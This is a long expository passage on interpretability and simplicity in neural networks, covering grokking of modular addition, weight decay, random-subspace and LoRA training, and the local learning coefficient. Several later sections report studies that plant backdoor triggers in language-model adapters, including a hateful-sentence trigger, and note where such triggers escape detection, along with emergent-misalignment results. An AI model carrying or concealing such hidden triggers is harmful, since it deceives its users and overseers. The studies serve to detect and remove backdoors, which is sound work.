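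Sparsity among neurons may even work against sparsity among frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty on the weights, the network never grokked. They suggest that the penalty pushes the network to use fewer neurons, while the algorithm needs to spread its computation over many. Moderate dropout did lead to grokking, but the embeddings were much less concentrated in a few frequencies, and the networks used five to nine of them instead of two to five. Weight decay therefore gave the clearest solution of these three kinds of regularisation, though the dropout networks may have needed more training.

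### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and reported that similar networks often use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which just adds the two embeddings. The clock requires multiplying the inputs, which transformers with constant attention can't easily do.

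Their "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 are at 60° and 120°, so their midpoint is at 90°. The midpoint of 1 and 5 is also at 90° but closer to the centre, and that of 8 and 10 is on the opposite side, at 270°. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because

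|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

This doubles the midpoint's angle, and both 90° and 270° become 180°, the position of 6.

The two algorithms give different scores to an answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, this distance is zero and the network can't determine which line the midpoint is on. Other circles, with different frequencies, make up for this. One constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs using its main circle alone and on 91.4% using three circles.

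Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart using two measures, neither of which concerns simplicity. The first measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input, and was 99% for a typical pizza network and 33% for a typical clock network. The second measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs, and was 0.17 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock. Both networks had perfect accuracy, circular embeddings and the same weight decay. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its attention strength and width. The pizza algorithm needs a simpler operation than the clock, but the researchers describe it as less intuitive.

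Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They looked at the inputs to all the MLP neurons that share a frequency, including in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and the pizza network, two directions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts. A survey of 703 networks of each type gave similar results. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

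Rank therefore doesn't distinguish the clock from the pizza, but it does distinguish both from a third type of network, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. That network's representation is more complex by rank because it uses four directions per frequency, yet deeper versions reach a simple circle of answers in fewer layers.

If this is right, people misread the middle of the algorithm even though the weight norm was low and the frequencies were few. Their account of the overall algorithm has held up better. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow one general plan. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of regularly spaced candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. In the table above, frequency 14 allows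 both 8 and 16, but frequency 35 rules out 16.

They also proved a bound on how many frequencies this takes. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies have a 90% chance of being enough for addition modulo 113, if the right answer must outscore every other by a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

### Explaining the MLP layer

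Nanda and colleagues knew what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other, so the only way to check that step was to run every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons do this in networks with constant attention.

Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase φ, which is how far its wave is shifted. In the neuron's output weights, the shift is almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve with thin rectangles:

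∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here k includes the factor of 2π/59, and the integral runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is the cosine the network needs in order to score the answer c.

The sum approximates the integral well even with few neurons. If a + b and c are both 0, the integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.785, an error of 18%. Twelve give 0.715, and 24 give 0.678, an error of less than 2%. In a real network with 512 neurons and four key frequencies, Yip and colleagues measured errors of 3–5%. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves the related result that a wide enough ReLU layer with suitable cosine weights almost certainly adds correctly even if its phases are random.

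Yip and colleagues also used the explanation to prove an upper limit on the error using only the weights, without running the network on every input. The computation needed grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. The limits were 48–70%, depending on the frequency. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these limits are more than nine times the actual errors. The researchers could not find an efficient way to account for errors that partly cancel.

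The explanation is also slightly incomplete. The pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in this network's output scores, but the clock formula explained 98%. The difference comes from a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which corrects the pizza formula's errors on opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar correcting circles early in training and proposed that weight decay later prunes them. Removing one of these circles early on cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, whereas removing all of them from a trained network left accuracy at 99.7%. Yip and colleagues used much weaker weight decay (0.01 instead of 2), which may be why the second waves still mattered in their network.

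### Is weight decay the cause?

Later experiments show that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient for a readable solution. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that plain multilayer perceptrons can grok modular addition without weight decay and end up similarly concentrated in a few frequencies, though it describes these checks as superficial. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also found grokking without weight decay. The weight norm rose throughout training, so the algorithm can emerge while the network becomes more complex by this measure.

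Weak weight decay can be enough too. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with a hundredth of the weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. However, they trained on 80% of the pairs, which by itself makes memorising less likely. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised without delay when trained on 60% or more of the pairs.

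Strong weight decay didn't guarantee a familiar solution either. Zhong and colleagues used twice as much weight decay as Nanda and colleagues, but only 34% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that met a strict test for circles. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the other embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers didn't explain the algorithms those networks used.

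The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues report that a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful.

Weight decay still helps in many settings, up to a point. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks with about 12,000 weights were trained to add modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of them grokked. That rose to 90% with a weight decay of 0.1 and fell to zero at 1.0, where the penalty was too strong for the network to learn. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) suggests that weight decay also helps networks keep their ability to generalise, since networks that had grokked without it lost that ability after about 10 million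 training steps.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes an explanation that fits most of these results. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and their sizes and phases at the start of training determine which one dominates. Weight decay then removes what remains of the others. On this account, a network could find the same solution without weight decay, but more of the other frequencies would remain.

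### Beyond modular addition

Most follow-up work stays close to the original task. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same kind of solution in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products of sines and cosines in a network that adds numbers shown as pictures and draws the answer. The algorithm therefore doesn't depend on one architecture, but these results don't show that weight decay makes networks readable on other kinds of problem.

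The circle explanation worked less well for a closely related task, combining permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. McCracken and colleagues recount how one team extended the explanation to networks trained on this task. A later team examined networks trained under identical conditions and found that they sorted the permutations into groups instead. The first team had used a basis that worked for addition, and it led them to the wrong algorithm.

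Outside mathematics, the evidence is about accuracy or rank. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and attributed it to the size of the weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that strong weight decay greatly lowers the rank of a network's weights. Neither result shows that a person could follow the computation. As described earlier, weight decay reduced superposition in toy networks partly by discarding rare features.

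Modular addition may suit weight decay unusually well. A short, exact rule covers every example, so a network that learns it can drop everything it has memorised without losing accuracy. A language model also has to store many facts that follow from no rule, such as the names of capital cities, and weight decay can't replace those with an algorithm. Even where a compact rule exists, researchers may not already know the mathematics needed to read it, whereas they already knew about sines and cosines.

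## Restricting training to a few dimensions

Weight decay limits how large the weights grow. Researchers can also limit the number of directions in which training may move the weights, which gives training a low effective dimension. They can choose the directions at random, or require the change to each weight matrix to be a product of two thin matrices. Both methods can reduce the number of trained values by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but they differ greatly in what a person can learn from those values.

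### Random subspaces

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote all D weights of a network as one long list θ and computed it from a short list v:

θ = θ₀ + Pv

Here θ₀ is a random starting point and P is a table of random numbers with D rows and one column for each value in v. Training changes only v, which starts at zero. The researchers lengthened v until the network did at least 90% as well as one trained normally, and called that length the problem's intrinsic dimension.

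The main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. It has 199,210 weights, but training about 750 values was enough. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from two seed numbers, so storing the trained network takes 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793, which makes it very simple by description length.

The 750 values are unreadable, however. Suppose a network has four weights that start at (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3), and the first column of P is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Raising the first value in v by 0.4 changes the weights to (0.7, −0.4, 0.3, 0.5), so all four move at once. In the digit network, raising one value by 1 moves each of the 199,210 weights up or down by roughly 0.002. To say what that value does, someone would have to work out the combined effect of all these small changes. A different random table would lead to 750 different values. (For some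 larger networks, the researchers used a table made up mostly of zeros, so each value moves a random selection of weights.)

The values are unreadable because the coordinates are random, not because there are few of them. In a toy problem from the same paper, 1,000 numbers form ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. There are ten requirements, so the intrinsic dimension is 10. A person would choose ten coordinates that each control one group's sum. Ten random coordinates also suffice, but each of them changes all ten sums.

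*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability 1. The paper proves that this number stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so it can't be used to tell readable coordinates from unreadable ones. It describes all of a problem's solutions together, while the local learning coefficient describes one solution. The plain and rotated networks at the start solve the same problem with the same number of weights, so they have the same intrinsic dimension.

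Intrinsic dimension reflects how much a network has to learn. When Li and colleagues gave the digits random labels, a larger network needed 190,000 dimensions to memorise them, or 3.8 per image. They also compared 20 networks trained on the correct labels, with hidden layers of 50 to 400 neurons. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Width can affect whether features have to share neurons, so a measure that hardly changes with width is a poor guide to whether the neurons are readable.

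Researchers have since trained language models along random directions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) finetuned a version of Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion weights by training only 13 values. It reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This worked only with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training on example answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. In the version of the method that *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes, each trained value scales fixed random matrices in every attention and MLP module. Although there are only 13 values, reading them reveals nothing about what the model learned.

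### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

A has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. Together, A and B form an adapter of rank r. If r is 1, A is a single list of numbers a, and B is a single list b. Leaving out α, the adapter works as follows:

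1. It reads one direction of the input x by computing the number z = a·x.
2. It multiplies b by z and adds the result to the matrix's usual output.

Suppose a = (1, 0, −1) and b = (0.5, −1). For the input (3, 5, 1), z is 2 and the adapter adds (1, −2). For the input (2, 5, 2), z is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. So if we know what a represents, we can tell when the adapter has an effect, and if we know what b represents, we can tell what it adds.

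One MLP matrix in the language model Qwen3.6-27B has 5,120 inputs and 17,408 outputs, or about 89.1 million entries. A rank-64 adapter for it has about 1.4 million trained values, and a rank-one adapter has 5,120 + 17,408 = 22,528. The rank-one adapter has 30 times as many trained values as the digit network had in its random subspace, but they are easier to interpret because the adapter's two vectors, a and b, are directions in the model's activations.

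Higher ranks bring back the rotation problem. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point out that for any invertible r by r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

With two or more numbers between A and B, we can mix them freely without changing what the adapter does, so the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. At rank one, M is a single number, so we can only rescale z or flip its sign. But the researchers warn that "identifiability is not sufficient for interpretability". If one number has to represent everything that finetuning changes in a matrix, it will probably respond to several unrelated things.

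### What a reasoning adapter responds to

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) tested this by finetuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The finetuning used a rank-one adapter on each of seven matrices in each of the 64 layers. The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. Each adapter produces one number per token, 448 in total.

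| Test | Before finetuning | Rank-one adapters | Full finetuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

To find out what each of the 448 numbers responds to, Ward and colleagues gave a language model the 64 passages in which that number was largest. One number responds to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. Another responds to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity. The language model classified only 22% of the 448 as cleanly monosemantic, about the same share as for neurons in the original model. The adapters' numbers responded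 more often than those neurons to answers, instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that guide reasoning.

Most of the adapters' activity could be interpreted only with a sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers together. The autoencoder produced about 2,000 features. The language model judged 62% of them cleanly monosemantic and another 22% broad but consistent. One feature responds to "Hmm", another to "is" when it means "equals", and another to the formula for the volume of a sphere. The improvement suggests that the adapters' numbers mix several features, as can happen in narrow layers.

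These scores come from a language model that looked only at strong activations, which can make a neuron seem clearer than it is. The evidence that the directions do what their descriptions suggest is also weak. Removing all the MLP adapters badly damaged performance, so the adapters matter as a group. But adding individual directions to the model's activations to steer its output had little effect until the researchers used more than 50 times the normal strength. At that strength, the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait", and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

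### More directions, few at a time

If a single number has to represent too many things, an adapter could have more numbers and use only a few on each token. Masiak and colleagues built such an adapter by setting negative activations to zero and keeping only the few largest of the rest. This also means the numbers can't be freely replaced with mixtures of one another without changing what the adapter computes, so each number stays distinct.

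They trained small language models to follow instructions normally but repeat a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. They then searched for a group of adapter activations that was necessary and sufficient for this hidden behaviour, or backdoor. In one model, they put rank-64 adapters on nine layers. The group contained a median of 69% of the activations with ordinary adapters, and 7% with adapters that used only 8 of their 64 dimensions at a time.

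Removing a random group the same size as the circuit usually stopped the backdoor in the ordinary adapters but not in the sparse ones. With the circuit itself removed, the sparse version kept 98% of its improvement in following instructions, while the ordinary version kept 28%. A small, low-rank adapter doesn't necessarily keep a behaviour in one place. The experiment shows that sparsity makes a behaviour easier to locate and remove, but the researchers didn't interpret individual activations, so it doesn't show that sparsity makes each one readable.

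### Triggers that researchers planted

A stricter test is to hide something in an adapter and see whether it can be found from the adapter's directions. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained 48 rank-one adapters for Qwen3.6-27B, each of which made the model produce a short list of words after a trigger. In one adapter, the trigger "Norway" led to "rage, hate, destroy", and in another, the code 864 led to words about Sleeping Beauty.

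The researchers also trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. For the direction an adapter reads, 69% of the model's samples named the trigger when it was a theme such as Norway, but none did when it was a three-digit code. For the direction an adapter writes, the samples named the resulting words 85% of the time for themes and 21% for codes. As a control, the researchers checked the samples against a different adapter's words, and at most 2% matched.

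The failure on codes is a clear negative result, because the adapters could tell codes apart. They worked on 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and on only 0.1% of prompts with other codes. A rank-one adapter can therefore make a precise distinction that this method cannot recover from the adapter's direction. The 69% also depends on choosing the better sign for each direction, and counting both signs lowers it to 35%.

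### A simpler change may be a different change

Researchers often study rank-one adapters to learn what ordinary finetuning does, but the restriction can alter the behaviour they want to explain. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In a model with 32 billion weights, the rate of broad misalignment fell close to zero as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64, approaching the rate under full finetuning. This decline did not appear in smaller models.

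Some finetuning changes also aren't low-rank. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) examined a 3-billion-weight model after full finetuning on multi-step travel procedures. The changes to its matrices had an average effective rank of 888, and the best rank-128 approximation captured only 42.5% of their squared size. The other 57.5% may not have mattered for behaviour, since the size of a change doesn't measure its importance, but the result makes a rank-one account of such finetuning less plausible.

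Rank-one adapters are small enough to follow through training, which seemed to offer another way to understand emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the adapter's direction turned sharply around the time the behaviour appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rate of misaligned answers or recur in the later phases. Masiak and colleagues cite another study in which the same kind of turn occurred during training on harmless data. Plots of an adapter's direction may therefore not show anything about behaviour.

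### How the original model uses the change

An adapter contains everything that finetuning changed, so making it small makes that change easier to examine. But the effect of that change depends on the original weights. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 83.4% of the MATH500 problems before Ward and colleagues added their adapters. A feature that responds to "Wait" may help explain when the finetuned model reconsiders a step, but it doesn't explain how the model does algebra.

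Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that the change an adapter makes can be even simpler than its rank suggests. They put rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B and compared what each adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated account of the Battle of Trafalgar. On most tasks, the additions nearly all lay along one line. For a model trained to choose safe options, the ten words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet". On tasks where the model had to work out the identity of a disguised city or function, the closest words made no obvious sense.

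The researchers also trained single vectors directly, without an adapter. In one backdoor task, the model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still chose correctly on almost all new examples of this kind. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes where the last token attends, so that the token picks up information from the trigger when there is one. When they restored the last token's original attention queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. Because the vector is the same for every prompt, the original model must detect the trigger, using weights that finetuning never changed. Someone who examined only the vector would not find the trigger.

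## The learning coefficient as a measure of complexity

Restricting training to a few directions makes a network simple by design. A network trained in the ordinary way can also depend on far fewer directions than it has weights, because many changes to its weights don't affect its answers. The local learning coefficient measures this freedom, or degeneracy, around one trained solution. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

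### Measuring the volume around a solution

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient by volume. Suppose a trained network is at a minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the network's own. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this set shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. (Some cases add a logarithmic factor, which matters less.) A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there is plenty of room around the solution even at a strict tolerance.

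With a single weight w and a loss of w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. The volume here is a length, 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If a network has d weights and the loss rises like this in every direction, each weight contributes 1/2, so λ is d/2.

Now suppose there are two weights, u and v, and the loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with low loss form a diagonal strip. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, but its length stays the same as ε shrinks. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 rather than 1, even though there are two weights. The table gives the volumes when each weight can range from −1 to 1.

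| Loss | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of about | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 100 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 0.39 | 0.040 | 10 | 1/2 |

The second row shows that λ doesn't simply count directions. If the loss rises only as w⁴, the weight still matters but can be set less precisely, and it contributes 1/4 to λ. Lau and colleagues also give the example of the loss u²v⁴, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. At the point where both are zero, the loss has no curvature in any direction, so counting curved directions would give 0, but λ is 1/4.

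The coefficient is also related to description length. Halving a small tolerance takes about λ more bits to specify a setting that meets it.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Random changes to the weights should raise the loss less if the solution has more room around it. Their estimate is

λ ≈ t × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of the trained network)

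where t is n / ln n for n training examples, and the probability of sampling a setting is proportional to exp(−t × loss). With a loss of w² and t = 100, the sampled settings have an average loss of 0.005, and multiplying by 100 gives 1/2. With w⁴, the average is 0.0025, which gives 1/4.

The usual way to draw the samples is a noisy version of training:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of examples.
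3. Pull the weights slightly back towards their trained values and add random noise.
4. Record the loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLUs, because mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for these. The estimates were accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for most other networks, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. They also point out that the method assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

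The strength of the pull in step 3 is also hard to set. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the samples have to cover the minimum without straying into neighbouring ones. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found no good setting for Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to prevent this, the result depended on little except the pull.

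Their formula for a loss shaped like a smooth bowl shows how much the settings can matter. The estimate is

½ Σ sμ / (1 + sμ)

where μ is the curvature in one direction and s is a scale that depends on t and the pull. A direction with sμ = 99 adds 0.495 to the estimate, one with sμ = 1 adds 0.25, and one with sμ = 0.01 adds 0.005. If every direction were either steep or flat, the choice of s would hardly matter. But the curvatures in Pythia-1B have no such gap. Between s = 10⁴ and s = 10⁶, the estimate grew roughly as s^0.6, which means that a hundredfold change in scale made it about 16 times larger. For a model like this, a coefficient means little unless one also knows the scale.

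Estimates of the learning coefficient can be wrong even for very simple models. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials, for which the learning coefficient should be half the number of parameters, and got lower values. A likely reason is that high powers of small numbers are tiny. For an input of 0.5, the twentieth power is about one millionth, so the sampler can change that term's coefficient a great deal while barely affecting the loss. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials become the same function when the inputs are limited to a short interval, which can't be right because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

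*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the pull as ad hoc and notes that the sampler needs many passes through the data to converge. It proposes measuring the local volume directly, which takes only a few samples and works far from a minimum.

### What low coefficients go with

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on small photographs from ten classes. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised accuracy on new images. In most cases the training loss had fallen to zero, so it couldn't distinguish between the networks. A penalty on the sum of squared weights, which has much the same effect as weight decay, also lowered the coefficient.

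Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient to how much one can compress a network. They prove that the best description of n examples with a given kind of model can have an overhead of about λ ln n, where classical theory would give (d/2) ln n. By a less formal argument, they also estimate the number of bits needed for each weight if rounding may raise the loss by at most ε:

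bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

For a tolerance of 1/1,024, this gives 5 bits if λ is d/2, and half a bit if λ is a tenth of that. (A code can use half a bit per weight on average by describing several weights together.)

Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. At many points during training, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. The precision a model needed was closely related to its estimated learning coefficient, and a straight line explained 98% of the variation over much of training. This is useful independent support for the estimates, although the researchers warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

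The result is weaker evidence about interpretability, since a short description isn't always readable. The coefficient also rose as the Pythia models trained, so if neurons turned out to be easier to explain in the models with the lowest coefficients, that could be because those models had learned the least.

### Does training favour understandable solutions?

Some researchers give degeneracy a central role in explaining why neural networks work at all. Singular learning theory proves that a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, prefers solutions with a low value of

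n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient 5 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss counts 10 against the first solution and the lower coefficient counts about 35 in its favor, so the learner selects it. With 10,000 examples, these amounts become 100 and about 46, so the learner selects the solution with the lower loss. If two solutions have the same loss, the learner always selects the one with the lower coefficient once there are enough examples.

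Optimists about interpretability argue that ordinary training has a similar bias, even without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. A general rule needs fewer precisely set weights than a solution that memorises its examples, so training would tend to find general rules, which people can hope to understand. On this view, there is much less to interpret in a network than its parameter count suggests.

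Sceptics reply that even a large reduction may leave far too many effective parameters for a person to understand. If a network with a trillion parameters has only 100 million effective ones, a person who spent one second on each would need more than three years without a break, and would then have to work out how they combine. Sceptics accept that training tends to produce simpler solutions, but doubt that it makes networks simple enough for people to understand without explicit pressure towards simplicity.

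The Bayesian formula gives them another argument. With ten trillion training tokens, it favors an extra unit of λ if that lowers the average loss by as little as 3 × 10⁻¹². The formula therefore favors language models that store rare facts and exceptions when trained on that much data, since its preference for simplicity rules out only complexity that lowers the loss by less than this.

It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to ordinary training. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the link between gradient-based training and the Bayesian learner a hypothesis with some support. And "simple" here means simple for a particular kind of model. To show this, Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

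f(x) = w⁸ · (identity function) + (1 − w⁸) · (random lookup table)

Near w = 0, the model is almost exactly the lookup table, and small changes in w hardly affect it because w⁸ is tiny. The squared error grows as w¹⁶, so the lookup table has a learning coefficient of 1/16. Near w = 1, the squared error grows as (w − 1)², so the identity function has a coefficient of 1/2. The lower coefficient favours a table of random entries over a function that returns its input unchanged.

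Lau and colleagues consider this example contrived, since the weights of a real network define an algorithm instead of blending two ready-made ones. But Lakkapragada mentions a less artificial case in a footnote, in which a wide network that had memorised a wave had a lower coefficient than a linear model that used the right sines and cosines. This is weak evidence, because the two models had different architectures and Lakkapragada didn't publish the details. Still, it is a reason not to assume, when comparing different kinds of network, that a low coefficient means the network has learned a general rule.

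### When degeneracy hides structure

Even if a degenerate network implements a simple algorithm, its degeneracy can make the algorithm harder to see. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this is a central obstacle to interpreting networks. One cause of degeneracy they identify is that activations within a layer can depend on each other.

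The (u + v)² example shows the problem. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and a neuron in the next layer receives input from them with weights of 5 and −4.9. A person looking at the weights would see two strong influences working against each other, but their combined effect depends only on the sum of the weights, which is 0.1. Two weights of 0.05 would have the same effect and be much easier to read. The learning coefficient is the same in both cases because both settings lie on the same line of equivalent solutions.

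Degeneracy can also arise in a similar way when the effects that neurons have on the output depend on each other, or when ReLUs switch on for exactly the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue informally that networks made of separate modules are more degenerate, because each module can change internally without affecting the others. If so, more degenerate networks would tend to have a structure that people can study in parts, but their weights would be less informative. Methods that rewrite a network to remove degeneracy are meant to keep that structure while making the weights more informative.

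Bushnaq and colleagues think the standard learning coefficient needs two changes before it is suitable for interpretability. The standard version treats two weight settings as equivalent if they have the same average loss, even if they make different mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the loss with the average squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original's. This also guarantees that the original network is at a minimum of the new loss.

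The other change is to stop at a chosen tolerance ε instead of letting it shrink to zero. Suppose the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴. At a tolerance of 0.01, the w⁴ term dominates and the coefficient is about 1/4, but at a tolerance of one millionth, the w² term dominates and the coefficient is about 1/2. If a trained network consists of an algorithm plus some noise, the coefficient at a small tolerance would include the noise as well. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as twice the coefficient at the chosen tolerance, and say that how to choose the tolerance is an open problem.

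### Readable and scrambled weights

Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that one can smoothly undo. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) states the same result. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Near the solution, the change of coordinates stretches or shrinks every small region by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂.
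2. The new volume of low-loss settings therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε).
3. A constant factor doesn't affect how fast the volume shrinks as ε approaches zero, so λ is unchanged.

Rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron without affecting the output changes the weight norm and measures based on curvature, but not the learning coefficient. This invariance is desirable in a measure of complexity.

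But those differences can be what matters for interpretability. Suppose we store a network's readable weights as new numbers, each a random mixture of all the old ones. If the mixing is a rotation of the whole list of weights, it can be undone exactly, so the coefficient stays the same. But the new numbers are as unreadable as the 750 values that trained the digit network in a random subspace. The coefficient alone therefore can't distinguish readable weights from scrambled ones, just as it couldn't distinguish the plain and rotated networks at the start. Training might still tend to produce both low coefficients and readable weights, but only experiments can show whether it does.

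The coefficient also doesn't identify which algorithm a network uses unless one specifies which changes to the network are allowed. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two ways of adding modulo p that give identical predictions. A lookup table stores separate scores for every pair of numbers, which allows p²(p − 1) independent changes to the predictions. A shared rule uses the same scores for every pair, shifted to line up with the correct answer, which allows only p − 1. The coefficient is half the number of independent changes, so for addition modulo 113 it would be 715,064 for the lookup table and 56 for the rule.

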